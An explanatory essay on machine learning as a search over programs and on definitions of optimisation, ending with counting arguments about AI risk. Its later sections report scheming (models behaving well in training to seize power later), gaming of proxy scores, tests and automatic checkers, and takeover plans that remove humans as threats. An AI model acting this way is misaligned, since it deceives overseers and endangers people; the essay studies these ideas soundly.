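# Machine learning as a search through possible programs, and what that predicts about AI behaviour

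## How machine learning searches for a program

Machine learning is a family of methods for making computer programs without writing out their instructions. A developer defines a large collection of possible programs, chooses a way of scoring them, and runs an algorithm that searches for one with a good score. Developers made chatbots, image classifiers and the systems that beat champions at Go this way. Researchers can so far only partly describe the rules these systems use to turn inputs into outputs.

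AI safety researchers have drawn predictions from this description, because a search can return a program that the person who set it up never had in mind. Some argue that trained systems will end up with goals no developer chose, or will exploit any gaps in the score. Others conclude from the same description that trained systems will mostly do what their training examples suggest they should. The disagreement is about details of how the search works.

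### Noughts and crosses by trial and error

Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* explains the idea with noughts and crosses. A programmer could write a playing program by hand, as a list of instructions about which square to take when, but would need to know how to play well. A programmer who knows less could instead specify only the program's form, which takes the moves made so far and outputs a legal next move, and let a computer try different ways of filling it in.

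A search space is the set of candidates that a search can return. Here it contains every possible rule for choosing a next move based on the moves so far. The score is the number that the search tries to raise, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a defeat. When a low number is good, as with a count of errors, practitioners call it a loss, and the search tries to lower it. Cotra lists the training data, meaning the examples used to score candidates, as a separate ingredient, though in a game the candidates generate the data themselves by playing. The last ingredient, the search algorithm, determines which candidates to try and in what order.

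The simplest search algorithm lists every strategy, plays each against all the others and keeps the one that wins most often. This is possible in principle because the game lasts at most nine moves, with at most nine choices at each, but there are too many strategies to do it in practice. A complete strategy for the first player needs an opening move, an answer to each of the eight replies, an answer to each continuation after that, and so on, which gives 9 × 7⁸ × 5⁴⁸ × 3¹⁹², or about 10¹³³ strategies. The true number is lower because some games end early, but it is still too large for any computer to list. Any practical method therefore has to leave nearly all of its search space unexamined, even for a game this simple.

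Local search starts with one candidate and improves it in small steps. In Cotra's version, the computer begins with a random strategy, changes a handful of its moves at random until the changed strategy beats the old one, and repeats. The final strategy beat its predecessors, though the person who ran the search may still be a poor player. The strategy may also be far from the best one in the space, and a different random start could have led to a different one.

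Cotra thinks machine learning methods resemble natural selection more than they resemble a person learning, and so prefers words like "search" and "select" to "learn" and "teach", but also calls this largely an empirical question.

### One step of gradient descent

Searching by random changes takes too much computation when a candidate has billions of adjustable numbers, because almost all such changes are useless. Gradient descent instead calculates how to change each number. A model with two adjustable numbers is enough to show how this works.

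A simple example is the straight line y = a·x + b. The numbers a and b are its parameters, and the search space is every pair of values they could have. The training data might be two points, (1, 3) and (2, 5). The loss is the squared error, calculated by squaring the gap between the predicted and actual y at each point and adding the results.

With a = 1 and b = 0, the line predicts 1 and 2 where the data have 3 and 5, so the errors are −2 and −3 and the loss is 4 + 9 = 13. If a increases slightly while b stays fixed, the loss changes at a rate of 2 × [(−2 × 1) + (−3 × 2)] = −16. If b increases slightly while a stays fixed, the rate is 2 × [(−2) + (−3)] = −10. Both rates are negative, so raising either parameter slightly lowers the loss, and raising a lowers it faster. The two rates together are the gradient. A step of gradient descent moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the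 loss, by an amount proportional to its rate. With a step size of 0.05, a rises from 1 to 1.8 and b rises from 0 to 0.5. The predictions become 2.3 and 4.1, and the loss falls to 1.3. A second step brings a to 2.05, b to 0.66 and the loss to about 0.14. Further steps approach a = 2 and b = 1, which give the line through both points.

A formula gives the best a and b for a straight line directly, but neural networks have no such formula, so developers train them with gradient descent. Practitioners call most of a network's parameters weights. Cotra's miniature network takes in three numbers, uses six weights to combine them into two weighted sums, and replaces any negative sum with zero. Four more weights combine the two results into two outputs in the same way. Each setting of the ten weights is a candidate program, and each training step requires ten rates, compared with two for the line.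 The largest networks Cotra described, as of 2021, had hundreds of billions of weights. Developers usually compute each step from a small random sample of the data, which is why the standard method is called stochastic gradient descent.

Cotra compares a gradient to trying every possible direction at once, but the comparison holds only for small moves. A gradient gives the slope at the current weights and doesn't show whether there are better settings far away, so a training run follows a single path and tests only the settings along it.

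### A point in program space, or a region of it

In a 2017 essay, Andrej Karpathy, then in charge of AI at Tesla, called this way of making programs "Software 2.0". In what he called Software 1.0, a programmer writes explicit instructions and so picks out one point in the space of all possible programs. In Software 2.0, the developer writes an architecture, which fixes how many layers a network has and how they connect, but leaves the weights open. A reader's summary, *Some of my notes from Andrej Karpathy's Article on Medium here* (2021), repeats Karpathy's description of the architecture as a skeleton that identifies a subset of program space to search. According to Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)*, a page on a lecture version of the essay, this subset is continuous, and gradient descent and backpropagation (a fast way of computing how the error changes with each weight)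 make the search efficient. Ordinary source code has no gradient to follow, because changing one character usually breaks a program, whereas changing one weight a little usually changes a network's output only a little.

This changes the developer's work. The abstract of a later talk, Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, describes attention moving from designing an algorithm to curating datasets, which influence the resulting code only indirectly.

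A trained network is still a program, made up of a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and replacements of negative numbers by zero. Anybody could have typed in its weights by hand if they had known which numbers to type. Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) give everyday examples of tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as picking out the log entries that should trigger an alert or repairing a badly formatted data file. Their system turns an ordinary-language description of a task into a compact set of weights, which a small fixed model then runs much as an interpreter runs source code.

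### Programs the search cannot return

An architecture also excludes some programs. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can compute as its input gets longer. This is consistent with a well-known theorem, which Cotra mentions, that a sufficiently large network can represent virtually any function from one list of numbers to another, because the theorem lets the network grow as large as the function requires. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results on these limits. Theorists compare a transformer with a circuit of logic gates whose depth does not depend on the length of the input. Such a circuit can perform many operations in parallel but only a bounded number in sequence.

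*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well small transformers do in a single pass on a task that a short loop of ordinary code solves perfectly. The program receives a list of rotations and has to give the final orientation of an object that has 60 possible orientations. The researchers supplied the correct running answer at every position during training, so that a lack of feedback could not explain a failure. Networks with two layers kept track of about 8 rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. When four-layer networks were instead trained to write out the running answer after each rotation, they were perfectly accurate at every length tested, up to 128. Replacing the written steps with filler reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

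These figures describe the weights that training found, and better weights might track a little further. The stronger claim, that no fixed-depth transformer can handle this task at every length in one pass, depends on a long-standing conjecture in complexity theory that two classes of circuit, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Results for more restricted transformers do not need the conjecture. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites Hahn's 2020 proof that transformers with "hard" attention, which read only from the highest-scoring positions, cannot compute whether a string contains an odd number of ones (parity). *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that fixed-depth transformers whose numbers have constant precision cannot count without limit.

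A written chain of thought lifts the restriction because each new word is fed back in as input, and the network then makes another pass through its layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers that can do this are strictly more powerful than those that can't. The programs that training can reach therefore depend on how developers run the network as well as on its architecture.

Training can also fail to find a program that the network is able to represent. He and colleagues included a variant of their task that shallow circuits can solve completely. Their four-layer networks, working without written steps, got only a quarter of the answers right at length 128 because training did not find that solution. They also put the original puzzle in words to Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model. It solved 62% of problems with four rotations when it used a chain of thought, and at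 most 3% without one. Two-layer networks trained for the task had managed eight rotations, so too little depth probably does not explain the failure without a chain of thought. *Revisiting ERM in the LLM Era* (Galanti, 2026) reports a similar failure of training for parity and for testing whether a number is prime. Networks trained by gradient descent stayed at chance on these rules, while a search over ordinary source code, with a language model proposing the candidates, recovered the exact rule from a handful of examples.

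### Weights, behaviours and algorithms

"The program" that training finds can mean the weights, the behaviour they produce, or the method by which they produce it. Resolving several disputes about AI behaviour requires distinguishing these meanings.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, defined the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function it implements. A function here is a complete list of which output goes with which input. In symbols, the map M from the set Θ of weight settings to the set F of functions sends a setting θ to the function f_θ. Many settings implement the same function. In Cotra's ten-weight network, doubling the three weights that lead into one hidden unit and halving the two that lead out of it changes five weights but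 leaves every output the same. Swapping the two hidden units, along with all their weights, also leaves every output the same.

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network small enough that its possible functions can be counted exactly. It takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs allow 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights, but its users care about the function those weights produce. If one function takes up a much larger region of weight space than another, a search over weights may well be more likely to find the first, even when both fit the training data perfectly. Experiments have to determine how far this carries over from random sampling to gradient descent.

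Two programs can give the same answers by different methods. One might add numbers below 100 by looking up the sums in a table, and another might add column by column and carry. They implement the same function on those inputs, but only the second works on larger numbers. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can likewise do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on inputs that training never covered. It concludes that testing a model's outputs is not enough to establish that the model is safe. At most, the training data determine behaviour on the training inputs. The rest depends on the inductive bias of the training method, which is whatever makes it settle on one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well.

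### Where searches happen

Training is a search over weights, but it is not the only search around an AI system.

A running system may also search over moves, answers or plans while its weights stay fixed. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a trained network proposed promising moves and a hand-written search procedure improved on them. A language model that drafts fifty answers and submits the one that passes a test does something similar. People designed both of these searches and can read their code. Whether a trained network ever carries out an inner search, within its own computation and without anyone having written it, is a separate question. Good play is not enough to show that it does, because a large enough table of good moves would also win games.

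Developers also search when they train several models, compare them and release one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI development with industrial chemistry: engineers adjust the data, architecture and training method to reach a target loss, but unlike chemists they do not know in advance what other properties the product will have. Developers choose among perhaps dozens of models, far fewer than the possible settings of a network's weights, so this selection is weak by most measures of optimisation power. Unlike the training loss, though, the criteria for this selection can include anything developers look at. If they discard every model that fails a safety test, they select for passing the test, and a model might pass for reasons other than being safe.

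Training a language model usually involves several searches in a row, each starting from the weights that the previous one returned. Pretraining scores the network on how much probability it gives to the next fragment of human-written text, so the score favours whatever a person would probably have written next, including mistakes.

Fine-tuning continues from there on a smaller, selected dataset, such as instructions paired with good responses or text written by specialists. The score is often calculated the same way, but on different examples.

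In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions and is scored on how they turn out. The score might be a human rating or the result of an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that the model shapes its own training data, since its actions determine what it gets feedback on.

According to Cotra, how far a search can go depends on what the score rewards. Rewarding imitation of people leads, at best, to a program that approximates people, though developers could run many copies of it at high speed. Rewarding human approval can take the search further, because people recognise good work that they could not have produced. Rewarding what works in practice, such as an efficient chip or a valid proof, could take it further still, to strategies that nobody would have thought of or recognised as good beforehand.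 Cotra adds that developers would often save effort by having a human judge only 1% or 0.1% of a model's actions and training a second model to predict the remaining judgements. The main model would then be trained to maximise a prediction of how people would judge its work. That prediction is a proxy score, a number that stands in for what people want but can differ from it.

### What people predict from this

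People worry most about the prediction that training will produce goals nobody chose. Many programs earn the same score on any set of training data, and some may pursue an aim that only coincided with the intended one during training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values involve so many special cases that a shortcut which complies with them on most training inputs can be simpler than a program that actually follows them, and that training may settle on the shortcut. A related prediction is that if the training score is a proxy for what people want, a hard enough search may find ways to raise it that do people no good. Training may also produce networks that run searches of their own, since planning helps with so many tasks, and such a network may rank its plans by a different score from the one used to train it.

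Valle Pérez and colleagues, by contrast, predicted that networks will generalise well. They argued that the parameter-function map strongly favours simple functions and that real problems tend to have simple structure, so a search over weights should usually find a function that fits new cases too. People who expect networks to learn unchosen goals also think training favours simple solutions, but the two groups disagree about whether the intended behaviour is the simple one.

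The last prediction, which follows from Cotra's comparison of scores, is that AI should advance fastest where a machine can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. Karpathy made much the same claim in 2025. If it is right, the most intensive searching will be done against automatic checkers, and it will have an enormous number of chances to find any gap in them.

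## What makes something an optimisation process

To predict what a hard search will do, we need a way to tell hard searches from easy ones, and searches from processes that reach an end state without searching for it. In mathematics, optimisation means finding the input that gives a function its highest or lowest value. AI safety researchers use the word more broadly, for anything that pushes the world into a narrow range of outcomes, such as a training run, a chess program or a team building a house, but they have not agreed on a definition of this broader sense. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, says people feel they know optimisation when they see it, and lists finding a definition among the group's core problems.

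### The size of the target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave the best-known definition in *Optimization* (2008). It needs a space of possible outcomes, a measure of how much of that space any group of outcomes takes up (for a finite list, one can just count them), and a preference ordering that ranks outcomes from worst to best. Then:

optimisation power = −log₂ (size of the set of outcomes at least as good as the actual one ÷ size of the whole space)

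Suppose a program draws 1,024 candidates at random from a large space and keeps the best. On average, 1/1,025 of the space will be at least as good as the winner, so the program has exerted −log₂(1/1,025), or about 10, bits of optimisation. Each doubling of the number of draws adds about one bit, so 20 bits would take about a million draws.

Ties reduce the number of bits of optimisation, because the measure counts every result at least as good as the one achieved. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, ranks the eight possible results of three coin flips by their number of heads. One result has three heads, so getting three is worth 3 bits. Four results have at least two heads, so getting exactly two is worth 1 bit. Seven have at least one head, so getting exactly one is worth 0.19 bits.

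Yudkowsky wanted to use the definition to make predictions. Somebody playing against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, can foresee that Deep Blue will win, but not the final position or the moves that lead to it. (Anyone who could predict all of its moves could play as well as it does.) To predict where billiard balls will stop, by contrast, one normally has to follow every collision. The chess prediction requires knowing which outcomes the program's play favours and how strong the program is. The stronger the program, the more confidently one can expect an outcome near the top of its ordering.

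### Recovery from disturbance

Alex Flint proposed in 2020 that an optimising system is one that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. This definition doesn't require a ranking of every outcome. A building crew with a blueprint and a stock of materials qualifies because it rebuilds a wall if somebody knocks it out. Moving billiard balls don't qualify, because a nudge to one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

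The definition applies to a whole system and doesn't divide it into an agent and the thing the agent works on. A tree, for example, regrows lost branches and keeps growing upwards, though no single part directs the growth.

Flint's definition helps predict which interventions will fail. A small interference may change the route an optimising system takes, but it won't change where the system ends up. To stop the system, somebody has to push it out of its basin, for example by sending the builders home.

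### Trying candidates or acting once

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that Yudkowsky's measure does not distinguish between two very different kinds of process. A selection process can produce any candidate in its search space, evaluate it, discard it and try another, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile flies a single path, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

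This matters for counting bits because a selection process has an explicit search space and score, so anyone can compare its result with a random candidate. The missile made only one flight. To measure its optimisation power, we have to imagine the other flights it might have made and decide which of them count as unguided, and people could reasonably disagree about both.

Engineers often build powerful controllers by putting a selection process inside them. A chess program plays each game only once, but it considers and rejects many moves before choosing one. Such a search is limited by the accuracy of its model. A chess program's model can contain the exact rules, but a robot that searches for plans using an inaccurate model of a kitchen may find one that scores very well in the model but breaks plates in the real kitchen.

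Demski offers the distinction as a rough grouping without a formal definition. He counts a gambler choosing between slot machines as an example of control. The gambler can return to any machine at any time, as in selection, but loses money on every bad choice.

### Good results without an optimiser

One can apply Yudkowsky's or Flint's definition without knowing how a system works inside. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) gives counterexamples to such definitions when they call a system an optimiser if some quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaving at random. A bottle cap passes this test, because without it the water in the bottle would evaporate or spill. But the cap is only a rigid object, and any optimising took place when somebody designed it.

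Filan concedes that Yudkowsky's own version can exclude the bottle cap, since "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than "something that prefers water to stay in bottles". Filan's second example, a liver, is harder to exclude this way because it is complicated. Its owner would earn nothing without it, and almost nothing else it could do would make its owner much richer, yet it would be absurd to call it an optimiser of its owner's bank balance.

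Flint's definition excludes a bottle cap because a water molecule that escapes the bottle has no tendency to return. Flint also argues that a person earning money is part of an optimising system, but that asking whether the liver or another organ does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

Tests that compare the result with and without a system can also miss real optimisers, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Consider a chess program with an equally strong program standing by to take over if the first one fails. Removing the first program wouldn't change the result, so the test would miss it, even though it was choosing every move in order to win.

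*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) uses the bottle cap to motivate a definition based on internal structure. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. This separates what somebody optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for. For example, training optimises an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier doesn't usually search for anything when it labels a picture.

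The internal definition is meant to help predict behaviour in new conditions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a new maze, a network that plans routes to doors will find a blue door, while one that plans routes to red things will go with equal skill to a red object that isn't a door. Both would score the same in training, so the prediction depends on which objective the internal search uses. This assumes that an internal search makes behaviour coherent, but Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

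### Four cases

| Case | Optimisation power | Recovers from disturbance | Selection or control | Internal search for an explicit objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Some bits, if lower is better | Yes, within the valley | Neither | No |
| Thermostat | About 4 bits in the example below | Yes, within the heater's capacity | Control | No |
| Gradient descent | About 10 bits in the example below | Usually | Selection | Yes |
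| Chatbot answering a question | 2 or 17 bits, depending on the comparison | Sometimes | Control, unless it tries several answers | Unknown |

The ball gets a positive score in bits because most places in the valley are higher than the bottom. An observer's surprise at where it stops depends on what they already know. Altair imagines dropping probes through the clouds of an unfamiliar planet and finding that they gather in a few spots. This is surprising until one learns that the surface is covered in craters and that gravity makes the probes roll into them. The ball and valley form an optimising system by Flint's definition, but a weak one, because a small barrier can stop the ball. Dovetail accepts that this counts as optimisation and treats agents as the more interesting class of optimisers.

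Suppose an unheated room is equally likely to be at any temperature between 5 and 25 degrees, and the thermostat keeps it within half a degree of 20. That band is one twentieth of the range, which is about 4.3 bits of optimisation. If someone opens a window briefly, the temperature drops and then recovers. The thermostat stores an explicit target but never compares alternatives, so it doesn't meet the internal definition.

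Gradient descent meets all four definitions. In the earlier example of fitting a line y = a·x + b to two points, two steps brought the loss down to 0.14. If a and b could each be anywhere between −10 and 10, about one setting in 900 would have a loss that low, so the result counts as 9.8 bits of optimisation. If somebody changed a to 9 halfway through, the later steps would still lead to a = 2 and b = 1. A neural network has many good settings, so a similar change during training might lead to a different one.

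A chatbot that correctly answers a question with four options has exerted 2 bits of optimisation relative to choosing an option at random, or 16.6 bits relative to picking one word fragment at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. If somebody alters a word halfway through a longer answer, the model may correct the mistake or build on it. Writing an answer resembles control because the model produces each word once and that word affects the ones after it, but a developer who samples fifty answers and keeps one adds selection.

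We can only tell whether the network also searches internally by inspecting it. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of work by Beren Millidge, places direct and amortised optimisers at two ends of a spectrum. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each problem as it arises, while an amortised one evaluates a fixed function it learned earlier. A chatbot replying without a chain of thought seems closer to the amortised end, because it makes the same fixed sequence of calculations for each word.

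### How much depends on the measure

If a and b could range from −100 to 100, the same two steps of gradient descent would score 16.5 bits instead of 9.8, though the search would be the same. This is a serious objection to treating the number of bits as the strength of a process, but it matters less for comparisons. The starting guess, a = 1 and b = 0, already scored 3.3 bits on the narrow range and 9.9 on the wide one, so the two steps added 6.5 bits in both cases. A measure that favoured some values of a and b over others could change the number of bits added as well. Altair accepts that the score always depends on what one chooses to measure against, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate it exactly for most real problems.

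A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that his measure of optimisation power ignores effort, so an exhaustive search, which checks every candidate, would usually rank as the best method. Yudkowsky's answer is that optimisation power describes only the result, and that dividing it by the time and resources used gives something closer to intelligence.

The measure also doesn't account for how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and two possible actions. The first action always achieves the second-best outcome, for 2 bits. The second is equally likely to achieve the best outcome (3 bits) or the worst (0 bits), for an average of 1.5 bits. The first action therefore scores higher, even if the best outcome is worth a million pounds and the others are worth almost nothing.

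MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, looked for a replacement that would take account of such differences. They wanted a measure that changes smoothly, doesn't depend on the units of value, is zero when an action leaves the expected value unchanged, rises whenever the expected value rises, and scores a gamble as the average of its possible outcomes' scores. They proved that any measure with these properties is just expected value, with zero set at the value of not acting.

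They also describe a proposal from Scott Garrabrant that drops the averaging condition. It starts from the probability of each outcome if nobody acts and finds the smallest change to those probabilities that would raise the expected value as much as the action did. The size of that change is the amount of optimisation, so an action that changes a great deal for a small gain counts as little optimisation. But someone using the proposal still has to specify what would have happened without the action, which is the difficulty Demski raised about the missile.

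### An ordering for every outcome

The economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky that, without some limit on possible preferences, any behaviour maximises some of them. In an extreme example from Hubinger and colleagues, a brick perfectly maximises an objective that awards 1 point for doing exactly what the brick does and 0 for anything else.

Yudkowsky replies that a preference ordering is justified only if it makes predictions shorter. Suppose a coin lands in some irregular pattern over 30 flips. An ordering that ranks that exact pattern first scores the result at 30 bits of optimisation, but stating the ordering means writing out the pattern, which also takes 30 bits, so it saves nothing. Preferences don't shorten the prediction for a coin that always lands heads either, because "it always lands heads" is already as short as possible. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky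 says that talk of optimisation is useful when disturbances make the intermediate steps hard to predict but leave a narrow final outcome predictable. This brings his definition close to Flint's.

The reply rules out the brick, but it makes whether something counts as an optimiser depend on who is predicting it. Yudkowsky accepts that a powerful enough mind could predict a person mechanically, without needing to mention the person's goals. Filan considers this a defect, because anyone with a program's source code can in principle calculate what it will do, and that shouldn't stop the program from being an optimiser. Filan wants a definition that people could check against the code before running it, and said in a later review of the post that, as far as Filan knew, nobody had found one.

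Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or not to be hungry. All three descriptions fit the same runs but imply different behaviour in a new maze. Compression favours the shortest description that fits, which may be the wrong one. This is a more damaging problem than the brick, since people mostly want to attribute goals to AI systems in order to predict their behaviour in untested conditions.

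Biologists have also faced the suspicion that anything can be described as optimisation. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) argues that a claim of optimisation needs an exact definition of the quantity being optimised and a theory of the physical limits on it. Its example is the ability of some eyes to count single photons. Physics limits how well any eye could do, so the claim that vision is close to the best possible could have turned out false.

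### A solver with no path

A standard formula fits the line in a single pass, without a first guess to improve. Since it gives the exact answer, it scores more bits than gradient descent after any limited number of steps. But an error introduced halfway through the calculation carries through to the answer, so the formula doesn't meet Flint's definition. It also doesn't meet the internal definition, because it never compares candidates.

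Flint concedes that people would ordinarily call this optimisation, but replies that the definition is aimed at processes that keep driving the world towards a target despite interference. That focus is reasonable, but it has a drawback. A network that had learned something like a formula for good plans could produce them without any internal search. Finding no search in such a network wouldn't show that its plans were weak or harmless.

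### Applying the definitions to language models

Training a language model is optimisation under every definition here. The behavioural definitions are the easiest to apply to trained models, particularly when a model works as an agent that acts, looks at the results and acts again. A coding agent told to make a set of tests pass will often rewrite a file if somebody deletes it, which is the kind of recovery Flint describes.

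Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this sort of behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model moved one square at a time through grid mazes towards a goal. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its performance. When a locked door blocked its way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in matching mazes without a key.

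"It goes to the goal" therefore predicts most of this model's moves, and "it goes to the goal and is drawn to keys" predicts more of them. By Yudkowsky's test, the longer description is worth using if the extra accuracy justifies the extra length. The attraction to keys is fairly easy to notice in a small maze, but perhaps nobody would think to look for such a tendency in an open-ended task.

A model may also fail a task because it lacks the ability, and such a failure is weak evidence about its goals. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) therefore tests whether a model uses the abilities it has when a larger task calls for them. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not do so fully. Those models are now old, but the distinction between having an ability and using it still matters, because an agent that starts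 using more of its existing abilities could become much more effective without learning anything new.

As in Yudkowsky's point about Deep Blue, one can predict that a strong coding agent will pass the tests without being able to predict how. But the prediction concerns only the ordering that the agent's behaviour actually follows. If that ordering ranks programs by whether they pass the tests, it gives no reason to expect code that does what the user wanted in cases the tests don't cover. The agent may also pass the tests by a method the user would have forbidden.

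## Arguments from how many minds, goals and plans are possible

People who expect AI systems to end up with harmful goals often argue that many goals are possible and very few of them would be good for people, so a search will probably return a bad one. This is a counting argument, an inference from "there are more possible Xs than Ys" to "we will probably get an X". Counting works for a lottery because every ticket has the same chance, so if almost every ticket loses, yours probably will too. Training a neural network does not give every candidate the same chance, so anyone who counts candidates has to explain why the count matters.

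### Possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman called for a description of the structure of the space of possible minds. According to Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman expected the space to have many discontinuities and no single boundary between things with minds and things without them. He wanted researchers to compare systems instead of sorting them into two groups. His proposal included no prediction about which minds people would build.

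*The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008) estimates how many minds a general claim has to cover. Even if we consider only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim that all minds do something has about 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concludes that we should avoid generalising about all possible minds, since two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. To know what a particular mind will do, we have to look at how it is built.

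This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every sufficiently intelligent system must be kind. Predicting that AI will be unkind takes more premises:

1. Possible minds are extremely numerous and varied.
2. Only a tiny fraction of them want what is good for people.
3. Developers will, in effect, pick one at random.
4. So the mind they pick will almost certainly not want what is good for people.

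In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges contends that Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, have relied on the third premise for years, even if they sometimes retreat to claiming only that a dangerous AI is possible. Gyges compares this with a creationist argument that useful proteins could not have evolved because a random chain of amino acids would almost never work. Evolution modifies proteins that already work. For example, the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike. AI developers likewise start from existing models and from data that people wrote, so they never draw from the whole space.

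That is a strong objection to the third premise, but it doesn't show that the minds developers can build are safe. Human writing describes many harmful aims as well as good ones, and Gyges accepts that careless developers could still cause a disaster.

The second premise also has a technical problem. Yampolskiy treats minds as programs and proves that there are infinitely many, because a mind whose favourite number is N can always be copied with N + 1 as the favourite instead. But the same argument, starting from a friendly mind, gives infinitely many friendly ones. When both groups are infinite, "a tiny fraction" has no meaning without a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each part of the space gets.

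### Goals that would lead to scheming

Training removes many candidates because they score badly, so Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers an argument that counts only the goals that would lead to high scores. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of activity that training scores. A model could score well because it wants gold coins, because it wants something that nearly always comes with them (such as round gold things), or because it wants the reward itself. It could also be scheming, which means behaving well in training to pursue other goals later. A schemer might want to maximise paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. With any of these goals, it would collect coins now so that training didn't change its goal and it could gain power later.

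The strict version of the argument runs:

1. Models that aren't schemers need fairly specific goals to score well.
2. Schemers can score well with almost any long-term goal, provided scheming is a good strategy.
3. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The proviso in the second premise is substantial, because a schemer gains nothing unless its goal survives training and later has enough power behind it. Carlsmith considers both uncertain. One difficulty, which Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, comes from the same fact that makes schemers numerous. If any long-term goal produces the same good behaviour, training doesn't favour one such goal over another, so a schemer's goal may drift, for example from paperclips to staples. A model that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme.

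Carlsmith also doubts the last step. If Bob's city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still go to a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Training may similarly favour one whole class of model, even if other classes contain more possible models.

Carlsmith supposes, for illustration, that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome the ratio, which is a deficit of 100 bits in the terms of the previous section, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But those steps help only if something in training distinguishes schemers from non-schemers. If both get the same score, the score provides no bits on this question, however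 long training lasts. Carlsmith thinks their scores probably do differ, because a schemer has to work out how to behave and look for chances to defect, and this extra work may lower its score.

Carlsmith is persuaded by a vaguer version, the "hazy counting argument", but admits that it is unprincipled. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a good account of why training wouldn't select one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of possible goals still matters. For example, a model might in theory behave well so that the laboratory's staff get pay rises, but nobody gives that much weight because it requires one peculiar goal. Carlsmith's overall estimate of the probability of scheming was about 25%, based partly on considerations other than counting. The estimate was for a goal-directed model, somewhat above human level,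 that understands its situation and was trained on varied, long tasks with the standard methods of the time.

### Plans for hard tasks

Rob Bensinger applied similar reasoning to plans in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He considers a plan drawn at random from all those that could be written in some formal language, with weights that depend on length, given only that the plan would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as inventing fast software copies of human brains. He thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, regardless of who or what drew it up. He argues that success would require knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things, and that plans work more often if they gather resources and remove threats. People are a threat because they could build a rival AI, and their bodies, food, water and air are resources.

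One critic objected that most human plans don't begin with wiping out the competition. MIRI's essay anticipates this objection, arguing that humans share most of their values, abilities and ways of thinking, so their plans come from a small and unrepresentative part of the space of possible plans.

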